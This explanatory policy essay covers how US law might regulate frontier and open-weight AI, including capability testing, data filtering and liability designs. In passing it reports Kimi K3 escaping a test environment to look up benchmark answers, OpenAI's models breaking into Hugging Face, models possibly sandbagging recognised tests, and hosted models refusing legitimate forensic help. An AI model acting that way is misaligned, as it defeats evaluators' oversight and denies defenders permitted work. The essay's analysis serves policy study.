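On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It uses nearly the same figures as the FRONTIER Act. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

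The draft differs most in its procedure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to prove the danger to a federal judge before it could block a model. No other agency or official could suspend a model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators.

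The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

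Critics have a good case that the power to block a release under Anthropic's draft would be too hard to use. The department would have to persuade a judge first, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act can take effect before the hearing. If the developer published the weights before the judge ruled, a ruling for the department would achieve little. The delay matters less for a hosted model, because a court can still have it switched off.

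Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence, and the companies they assessed could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also objected that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, while the draft would override much state law on the subject.

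Hashim did say the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who defended the draft to Politico as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

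The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. The company does have a financial interest in making a block difficult, but after the June order it also has a respectable argument for wanting a judge involved. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of that concern by requiring written reasons and a quick hearing, without making the government wait for a ruling.

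### Would licensing end open release?

Opponents of restrictions on open weights had organised before the new bills appeared. In July administration officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model by distillation and threatened sanctions. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and give defenders the same tools as attackers. Within days the number of signatories grew from 25 to 77, including OpenAI and Google. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, put the number at more than 250 organisations by September.

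Many signatories had money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, and Meta, which publishes weights. But a recent incident supported their point about defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the leading American hosted models refused to process the forensic data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the break-in.

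Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Mike Masnick of Techdirt answered that Anthropic opposed banning open models but wanted to ban everything that made them good.

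Under a licensing law, the hardest question for open-weight developers would be whether approval covers altered copies. If every fine-tuned version of a covered model needed its own approval, few hobbyists or small companies could publish one. If one approval covered all later versions, someone could strip the safeguards from an approved model and legally upload the result. A regulator could avoid both outcomes by testing an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and approving it only if it was still acceptable. Models with few dangerous capabilities would pass, but some models that are safe enough to offer as a hosted service would fail. Licensing would then end open release only for the most dangerous models, which is roughly what Amodei proposed.

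Liability could do more damage than approval. A developer can plan for a one-time test, but if it had to pay for whatever strangers did with altered copies, its potential losses would be unlimited and it could not reduce them after release. Slater objects that many proposals assume one company makes a product and controls everything that happens afterwards, and notes that open-source developers persuaded California legislators to correct this assumption in recent bills. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for open-weight releases, which would legally protect developers who meet stated conditions.

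Supporters of prior review answer that published weights cannot be recalled, so a check after release comes too late. Opponents of a ban also cite the difficulty of containing weights. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud provider's servers, and that American law can reach both. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies and users would rarely look for it.

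MacCarthy's reply works best for large models, which need hardware that few people own. It is weaker for developers abroad. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill, and most of the capable open models are Chinese. If American licensing kept a dangerous model private but did not influence Chinese developers, a model with similar hacking skills might still be available for download within months. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to make safety compliance a condition of selling any model there, foreign or domestic, and to use that condition as leverage in its safety talks with China.

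## What tests can prove about a model's capabilities

Most of the bills in Congress would let an official or a judge stop a release because the model is too dangerous. Someone would then have to measure the danger, and training compute is only a rough indicator of it. Testing the model is more direct, but what a score proves depends on the kind of test and how hard the testers tried.

### Questions, simulations and trials with people

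The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) mentions a set of practical virology problems on which a leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists. Such a test is quick to repeat, so both sides in a lawsuit should get similar results. But it proves only that the model can give correct answers. Somebody with a correct answer about a virus still needs a laboratory, the right materials and practical skill to use it.

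In a task simulation, the model has to do the work itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its hacking simulations in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They include 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally need more than ten years' experience, and a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking into the whole network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

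AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran this simulation on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The network had a deliberate entry point and no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institutes therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when somebody directs it and gives it initial access, and a simulation can't support a much broader conclusion.

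Two simulations of the same skill can also give different results. The institutes gave K3 a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average. Moonshot's in-house test requires the same outcome but uses flaws in other software, such as the Linux operating system. K3 solved 33.3 percent of those tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If a law banned any model that could turn a known flaw into a full takeover, K3 would be banned based on Moonshot's test but not based on the institutes' benchmark.

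The third kind of test is a trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the people could use leading models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

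The people with models did somewhat better on parts of the work. For example, 68.8 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with either a moderate effect or none.

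Zhang and colleagues also tested novices, but on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was small, with 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice work. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could carry it out.

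A trial with people comes closest to measuring how much a model helps a stranger do harm, which is what a lawmaker wants to know. It is also the slowest test. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. No ethical trial can include the harmful act itself, so researchers have to test a substitute task, which always differs from the real one.

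### Why a low score proves little

Breaking into a test network proves that a model can break into that network. A failure proves less, because the testers may have phrased the task badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped the model too early. A test score is therefore only a lower bound, and the model's full ability can be much greater.

A model works through a task in tokens, and testers cap the number because each token costs money. This cap can lower the model's score. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises research that measured a model's hacking skill as the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours. When the researchers gave it 10 million tokens for each task it had failed, its score rose to 10.5 hours. A law that banned models scoring above five hours would have banned this one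 only on the second measurement.

Refusals can completely hide a model's skill. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on written questions about biological threats, the version it planned to release scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20 percent.

Further training can matter most of all. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. A version that Moonshot trained without removing any hacking material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in the in-house test, up from K3's 33.3 percent. Official testers examined K3 in July, so they could not have measured the skill that Moonshot added later.

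A developer that faces a ban above a certain score could also deliberately train its model to fail that test, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official checks. Researchers worry that a capable model could recognise a test and underperform without being trained to.

A test score is normally a lower bound on a model's capability. The main exception is cheating, which makes the score too high. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, as OpenAI's models tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study also found test questions posted in full on the internet. Testers therefore have to keep the answers away from the model before they can treat a high score as proof of capability.

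A high score on a properly supervised test is strong evidence in court that a model has a skill, while a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't. Under a capability-based ban, a high score therefore helps a prosecutor much more than a low score helps a developer's defence.

### OpenAI's search for the worst case

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how far above the first score an attacker could get. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argued that a proper risk assessment should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify a model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues modified the model themselves before its release, using OpenAI's best training tools. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but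 could not train such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers first made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused a harmful request and was as good as before at general tasks. They then trained one version for biology, with web search, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and keeping the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They compared the results with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

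| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large on several tests, partly because the refusals had gone | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others, and about level on four outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open models then available | Usually the best, by a small margin | Wallace and colleagues made no comparison |
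| Remaining weakness | Fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Scored zero on simulated networks unless the testers gave hints |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the danger from models that people could already download, and OpenAI published the weights. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the study is more useful to a regulator than an ordinary test score because it tested what outsiders could make the model do by modifying it.

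A determined attacker might have got further than Wallace and colleagues did, because their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were simple. They also probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same extra training. They found that most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, rather than ignorance of hacking. That may be why extra training helped gpt-oss so little in 2025 and Kimi K3 so much in 2026, since Moonshot trained K3 across hundreds of subjects at once.

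### Removing dangerous material before training

Safeguards added at the end of training do not last long once the weights are public. AISI says people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, and the safeguards of the open models it tested did little to hinder it. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less knowledge to uncover.

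The best evidence for this approach comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on data with text on dual-use biology removed. The models did as well as others on general tests but badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, even after an attacker had fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. That is a lot for a hobbyist, but only about one fifty-thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

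Partial filtering seems to achieve much less. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way.

In October 2026, before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried filtering hacking-related material out of the model's training. Maier (2026) gives the fullest outside account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking skill was rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later training, then removed both and kept ordinary programming. The filtered model, which Moonshot released, solved 81 percent of the in-house tasks, against 90.5 percent for the unfiltered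 version.

Filtering therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is still more than twice as good at this test as K3 was in July. Hacking and programming skills overlap heavily, so a developer probably can't remove much more hacking skill without making the model a worse programmer. Dangerous biology is easier to separate from what a useful model needs to know.

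Even the fall to 81 percent may be partly due to chance. Constantin gives four scores from this test, the fourth being 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If Moonshot used 21 tasks, filtering lowered the score by only two tasks, which could easily happen by chance. A larger test would make the result more reliable.

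Not every developer wants to remove such skills. The Chinese company Z.ai deliberately added security training to its GLM-5.3 model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai then found the model so good at exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

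### Which version, and how hard to try

A law on open-weight models should require tests of a version without refusals, because that version will probably be available soon after the release. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the provider lets them, so a regulator could give some credit for its filters, though the argument over Fable 5 in June showed how quickly the parties can disagree about whether a filter works. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of the American models that they compared with K3 to find out the most those models could do.

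The law also has to define how much effort counts. A ban on models that can complete more than half of a list of network intrusions is unclear unless it specifies the number of attempts and the cost. K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their hacking version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker can fail hundreds of times on a private copy of some software but would probably get caught doing so on a live system. A drafter could write "within ten attempts and $1,000 of computing time" so that developers know what to test.

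Some tests take far more money or time than others. AISI estimates that one full run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A fine-tuning study like OpenAI's can cost millions. The trial by Hong and colleagues would have taken participants nearly 24,000 hours if they had all attended every session. A large company can pay for all of these tests, but a university that publishes a model can probably afford only the simulations.

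Developers know their models best, but a ban gives them a reason to test badly, because an undiscovered skill can't stop the release. Public testers don't have that incentive. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, a week after hosted access opened and four days before the weights were due. Because they were rushed, their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill rested on a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. A legislature could let public testers set the procedure and charge large developers for the testing, and presume that a model is over the limit if its developer refuses to cooperate.

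Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that developers should produce. Hong and colleagues want checks in real laboratories before anybody relies on computer-based biology tests. Zhang and colleagues want long trials in which people work with a model, alongside the usual question sets. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish a with-and-without comparison, as Moonshot did. A regulator could combine these proposals by starting with the cheap tests and requiring a trial with people only for models that do well on them. None of the proposals sets the pass mark that a ban would need.

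### The margin of error

Suppose the limit is the ability to carry out half of all attacks of some kind, and testers give a model a random sample of 41. A model at that limit would solve 27 or more only about 3 percent of the time, and 14 or fewer just as rarely. Any result from 15 to 26 is inconclusive at the usual 95 percent standard. Testing ten times as many tasks would make that range a much smaller share of the sample.

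| Tasks in the test | Probably under the limit | Too close to call | Probably over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 to 14 solved | 15 to 26 | 27 to 41 |
| 410 | 0 to 187 solved | 188 to 222 | 223 to 410 |

The law has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt when a model's score falls in the uncertain range. In a criminal trial it should be the defendant, because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A licensing rule could instead require the developer to show that the model is probably under the limit. Some harmless models with scores in that range would then be refused a licence, but that is easier to justify for weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

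Chance can push a score up or down, but weak prompting, a small budget and refusals only push it down. A regulator who treats the measured score as the best guess will therefore tend to underestimate what models can do. One remedy is to set the legal limit somewhat below the dangerous level. At trial, opposing experts would still argue about whether the testers tried hard enough, as the government's chemists argued about AET. But with a model, each side could rerun the test in its own way and show the court the result.

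### Skills that somebody adds later

Moonshot trained K3 to be much better at hacking. If a stranger with the same resources had done so, the law would need a rule for whether Moonshot was responsible. California's SB 1047 would have based this on the size of the alteration. If the fine-tuning passed set limits on computing and cost, the copy would have counted as a new model, but the original developer would have had to consider any smaller change. Such limits are hard to rely on because the same amount of computing can add more skill as techniques improve.

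The assumptions in OpenAI's study suggest a limit on the first distributor's responsibility. The first distributor could be responsible for whatever a skilled team with a stated budget could make of the model on the day of release, using techniques known at the time. Anybody who spent more, or used a later technique, would be responsible for the result. A developer could meet this duty before release without guessing about the distant future. If regulators also kept a copy of the original model, as Hacker and Holweg propose, they could measure how much later training had added.

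The rule would leave nobody accountable for some harm, because people who publish altered models are often anonymous. The stated budget would also need regular updates, since a sum that buys a modest improvement this year may buy a large one next year.

### When the forbidden level becomes common

AISI found that open models lag hosted models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A fixed limit at the level of today's best hosted model would therefore start to affect open models within a few months. Once a developer abroad published a model above the limit, the ban would no longer keep the skill from attackers but would still stop domestic developers from offering it to defenders. The old export limits on computers had the same problem, and officials kept raising them.

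The forecasts are still unstable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

A law could instead compare each model with what is already available. Moonshot applies such a rule to itself. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that hosted models that had been public for at least three months were better at hacking. But those models had safeguards, and their providers could cut off customers. A comparison with other downloadable models would be fairer,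 and on Moonshot's own figures K3.1 Pro would have passed that test too, against DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

Wallace and colleagues point out that under a comparative rule, each release may add very little to the one before, but a long series of them can still bring open models to a dangerous level without any developer breaking the rule. For harms like a pandemic, a fixed limit makes more sense, even if it sometimes comes too late. For hacking, a comparison with existing open models seems the better choice, because defenders gain from the same skill and a fixed limit would go out of date within months.

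According to ChinaTechNews, China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. The draft describes what the tools do but not how well they must do it. Moonshot's filtered model still solved 81 percent of its exploit tasks, so unless the final rules set a level of skill, Chinese officials may have to decide whether a general programming model counts as a tool for finding flaws.

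## The four releases under each design

A release can be lawful under one rule and unlawful under another. In the table below, the intent rule punishes distributing a model so that others can use it to commit an offence, the capability rule bans models that score above a set limit, and the use rule makes the distributor pay for any loss a recipient causes by committing the offence. The offence is making fake intimate images in Release B and breaking into computers in the other three.

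| Release | Intent rule | Capability rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a company publishes a general model that is good at hacking | Lawful | Unlawful if the model is over the limit | The company pays, if a victim can trace the attack to its model |
| B: someone sells a model for making fake nudes | Unlawful | Probably lawful, because the model is weak | The seller owes damages but may be hard to find or unable to pay |
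| C: a hobbyist uploads a copy without refusals, "for research" | Depends on whether the note is true | Depends on the original model's skill and on how officials tested it | The hobbyist owes damages and probably can't pay them |
| D: a laboratory's hosted customer commits an attack | Lawful | Unlawful if the model is over the limit with its safeguards on | The laboratory pays |

Under the intent rule, the company in Release A could lawfully publish even the most capable hacking model, as long as it did not want anyone to misuse it. A legislature could require recklessness instead of purpose, but a court would then have to decide whether the model's danger outweighed its benefits. That would bring back the dispute about capability that an intent rule is supposed to avoid.

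The Release B model does serious harm despite its limited capability, so a limit on hacking scores or training compute would not apply to it. A legislature could set a separate limit on the ability to make fake nudes, but many general image models would probably exceed it too, as critics of the first Texas bill feared.

The hobbyist in Release C has not made the model more capable. If officials tested the original model with its refusals removed, the copy gets the same score, so both are lawful or neither is. If they tested it with the refusals in place, the original may have passed while the copy is over the limit. The hobbyist would then be the only lawbreaker, for a change that other people could easily make. Under the intent rule, a prosecutor would need evidence beyond the upload page, such as forum posts or messages, to show that the "for research" note was a lie. An objective purpose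 test wouldn't help much, because a reasonable person might believe the note.

The use rule works best in Release D, even though the laboratory had no part in the plan, because the laboratory can monitor the customer, close the account and pay. The laboratory might argue that the customer's crime broke the chain of causation, especially if the customer used a jailbreak. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would accept that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since a developer could otherwise install weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

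The invented use rule does not allow that argument, but ordinary US negligence law does. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts now tend to excuse a defendant for a third party's misuse only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have warned about misuse so often that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, so the result could vary by state.

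### How distributors would avoid each rule

An intent rule is the easiest to evade, since a distributor can stay silent or post a disclaimer. Stephen McFadden labelled his stimulant powders "not for human consumption", and such labels worked well enough that Congress amended the drug analogue law in 2018. But a seller who hides a tool's purpose also hides it from potential customers, so disclaimers are more useful to the hobbyist in Release C, who gives the model away, than to the seller in Release B.

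Evading a capability rule takes more money or skill. A developer can split an ability across several models that are each below the limit, as buyers in the 1990s linked computers not subject to export controls into powerful clusters. It can publish a weak model that someone else trains further, and Moonshot's later training of Kimi K3 shows how much hacking skill that can add. It can also release the model from a country without the rule, as foreign companies sold strong encryption while American exporters had to sell weak products.

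Chinese developers responded to US controls on advanced chips by training models with less compute, which Curl and Rozenshtein cite as an example of restrictions encouraging workarounds. They also warn that when newcomers can easily enter a market, a rule that binds only established companies may move the activity to less scrupulous providers.

Under a use rule, a distributor is safer when it is anonymous or far removed from the person who does the harm. Operators of websites that undress people in photos are often abroad and hard to identify. The internet provider Cox was easy to find but escaped liability because it had not intended its subscribers' copying. With an AI model, a fine-tuner, a hosting site and an app developer may all stand between the original developer and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was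 involved, let alone which model.

Longer prison sentences would do little about this. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so governments would gain more by spending on finding anonymous sellers than by raising the maximum penalty.

### How many of the accused are guilty

Suppose a hosting site receives 10,000 models in a year, 50 of them made for misuse. All the figures here are invented. Officials who look for signs of bad intent identify 60 percent of the 50 and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the other 9,950. Officials who test capability identify 90 percent of the 50 but wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest.

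| Test | Uploads for misuse, out of 50 | Other uploads, out of 9,950 | Share of flagged uploads made for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Capability | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Intent, after distributors learn to hide it | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The capability test misses only five uploads made for misuse, but about 92 percent of the people it flags had no bad purpose. There are 199 innocent uploads for each one made for misuse, so even a small error rate produces many wrong flags.

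The last row assumes that distributors learn to keep quiet, so officials find evidence of intent in only 20 percent of the 50. Half of the flagged uploads are still guilty, but officials now miss 40 guilty uploads instead of 20. An agency that reported only its success rate in the cases it brought would hide most of this failure.

The 498 flagged uploads are mistakes if the law aims to punish bad people, since many would probably resemble Release A, a capable model that somebody published in good faith. They may not be mistakes if the law aims to keep a dangerous skill out of circulation, whoever publishes it.

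No court should convict on an 8 percent chance that an upload was made for misuse, but that chance can justify a review if the potential harm is very large or the review is cheap. If each review costs $500, reviewing all 543 uploads that the capability test flags costs about $272,000, or roughly $6,000 for each of the 45 made for misuse. The intent test finds 30 of those 45 for $20,000, so the 15 more that the capability test finds cost nearly $17,000 each. That is worth paying if each of the 15 would otherwise help criminals steal millions.

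If each review is instead a $1 million fine-tuning study, the cost is about $12 million for each of the 45. Only a danger on the scale of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid would justify that.

The capability test also becomes more worthwhile once distributors learn to hide their purpose. Compared with the intent test, it needs about 34 more reviews for each extra upload it finds before they learn to hide, but only about 15 afterwards, because the intent test then finds so little. A government that starts with an intent rule may therefore have good reason to add capability testing later.

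### Who gives up lawful work

The best evidence on chilling effects concerns people who test systems for flaws, who often face legal risk under hacking laws. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents. They report in Lawfare that researchers had abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole areas because of legal risk. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io, adds that three of the researchers had received offers of "life-changing money" for flaws they had kept to themselves. A law that discourages researchers from reporting flaws may therefore leave those flaws for criminals or foreign governments to buy.

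All 36 interviewees had faced legal risk, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are. There is little other evidence. Doe and Whittaker (2026) write in *Under Pressure* that nobody had systematically explored legal threats against security researchers before their pilot survey.

A threat can come from a company as well as a prosecutor. *Research Threats*, an archive that disclose.io also publishes, had listed 75 threats against researchers by July 2026. In one, Microsoft publicly mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit after somebody released exploit code for unpatched flaws in Windows.

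A rule that requires a criminal purpose gives testers of AI models the most protection, because they know their own purpose and can usually document it. A rule that covers anyone who believes misuse is "likely", like Britain's hacking-tool offence, protects them much less. Under a capability rule, one tester could not send a dangerous model to another without an exemption, which a small research group might not qualify for.

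Capability rules are the riskiest design for hobbyists. Someone who fine-tunes models at home can't pay for trials with people, and may not know whether a change has put the model over the capability limit. Many would stop publishing, or publish without testing. An intent rule is safer for a hobbyist with an honest purpose, unless a jury has to infer that purpose from a badly worded download page.

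A use rule would worry hosting sites most. A site liable for everything downloaders did would probably refuse files from people it could not identify, including hobbyists. Limiting liability to the uses a site knew about would give it a reason not to check how people used the files.

Large developers can afford testing and lawyers more easily than anyone else, and Buytaert worries that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect those laboratories from competition. Liability may still make large developers cautious in ways that hurt customers. Hugging Face encountered this caution when leading hosted models refused to help it analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models.

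### Acting before or after the harm

In two papers published in 1984, the economist Steven Shavell offered a general answer to whether the law should act before harm occurs or make people pay afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four considerations: whether officials or the people running the activity know more about its risks, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether a victim would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

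*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) turns the first three into mathematics. A person can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would do harm h, society wants the person to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

Under liability, the person pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability q, and can't pay more than their assets, y. So the person minimises a smaller sum:

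x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Someone who could cause $490 million of harm, but has only $200 million in assets and a 20 percent chance of being sued, will therefore take only as much care as if the harm were $40 million.

A regulator avoids this problem by requiring a certain level of care in advance. But in Shavell's model the regulator can't see how dangerous each person's activity is, so it sets one standard for everybody, based on the average risk, which is too strict for safe activities and too lax for dangerous ones.

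An invented example shows how the two problems compare. Suppose care reduces the probability of an accident according to p(x) = 0.1 ÷ (1 + x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. A developer that spends nothing has a 10 percent chance of an accident, and one that spends $1 million has a 5 percent chance. Half of the developers have models that could do $490 million of harm, and the other half have models that could do $10 million. Each developer has $200 million and a 20 percent chance of being sued.

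| Spending on care | Model that could do $490 million of harm | Model that could do $10 million of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $6 million | Nothing |
| Under liability alone | $1 million | Nothing |
| Under one standard for all | $4 million | $4 million |

The cost of care plus the expected harm averages $13.25 million per developer under liability and $9 million under the uniform standard. The lowest possible average is $7 million. Regulation does better here, even though it makes the safe developers waste money. If every victim sued and every developer could pay in full, liability alone would reach the $7 million minimum and regulation would be the worse choice.

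Acting before harm occurs is therefore better when the possible harm exceeds the distributor's assets, when victims can rarely trace it to its source, or when developers' risks are similar enough for one standard to suit them all. In an extension of the model, officials also know something about the danger that developers do not, so a standard can correct developers who underestimate it. An AI testing institute with access to secret intelligence might have such knowledge.

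Release A meets several of these conditions if the model is dangerous enough, and nobody can recall its weights once they are released. Unless the attack could cause a catastrophe, liability suits Release D better, because the laboratory is known and solvent and understands its own system better than an official does. Suppose the hobbyist in Release C has $20,000 and a 5 percent chance of being sued. The hobbyist's expected loss is then at most $1,000, however much harm the copy could do, so liability gives no more reason to be careful than a certain loss of $1,000 would.

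Shavell's model doesn't settle Release C in favour of regulation, though, because it assumes that people must meet the standard before they can start. A regulator can impose that condition on a known company, but anonymous uploaders can ignore a standard as easily as they can avoid a lawsuit. The model also fits Release B badly, because it concerns accidents and the seller wants the fake images to exist.

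Legislators could also fix liability instead of replacing it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that compulsory insurance makes companies pay part of the cost of future damage in advance, because insurers that charge by risk charge careless companies more every year. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that could never pay the damages has no reason to insure against them. A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. Neither idea would do much about a hobbyist who has no insurer and doesn't belong to a group that shares liability.

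Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should support regulation, partly because lawsuits can take years or even decades. Weil replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Weil is right about harms a company can pay for, but when harms are larger than that, other people still bear much of the risk unless the law adds something like insurance.

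### Combining the triggers

Shavell's model also shows that regulation and liability usually work best together. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need alone, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous developers do more than the minimum. If developers could pay very little in damages or would almost never be sued, liability adds nothing to the standard.

A combined law on AI models could use each trigger for a different decision:

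- Capability decides who has duties. A developer whose model scores above a limit would have to test it without refusals and submit it for review before publishing the weights.
- Intent decides who is a criminal. Anyone who distributes a model so that others can commit crimes would be guilty, however weak the model is.
- Reasonable steps are a defence to claims for damages. A distributor whose model somebody misused could avoid paying by showing that it tested the model, acted on complaints and closed abusive accounts.

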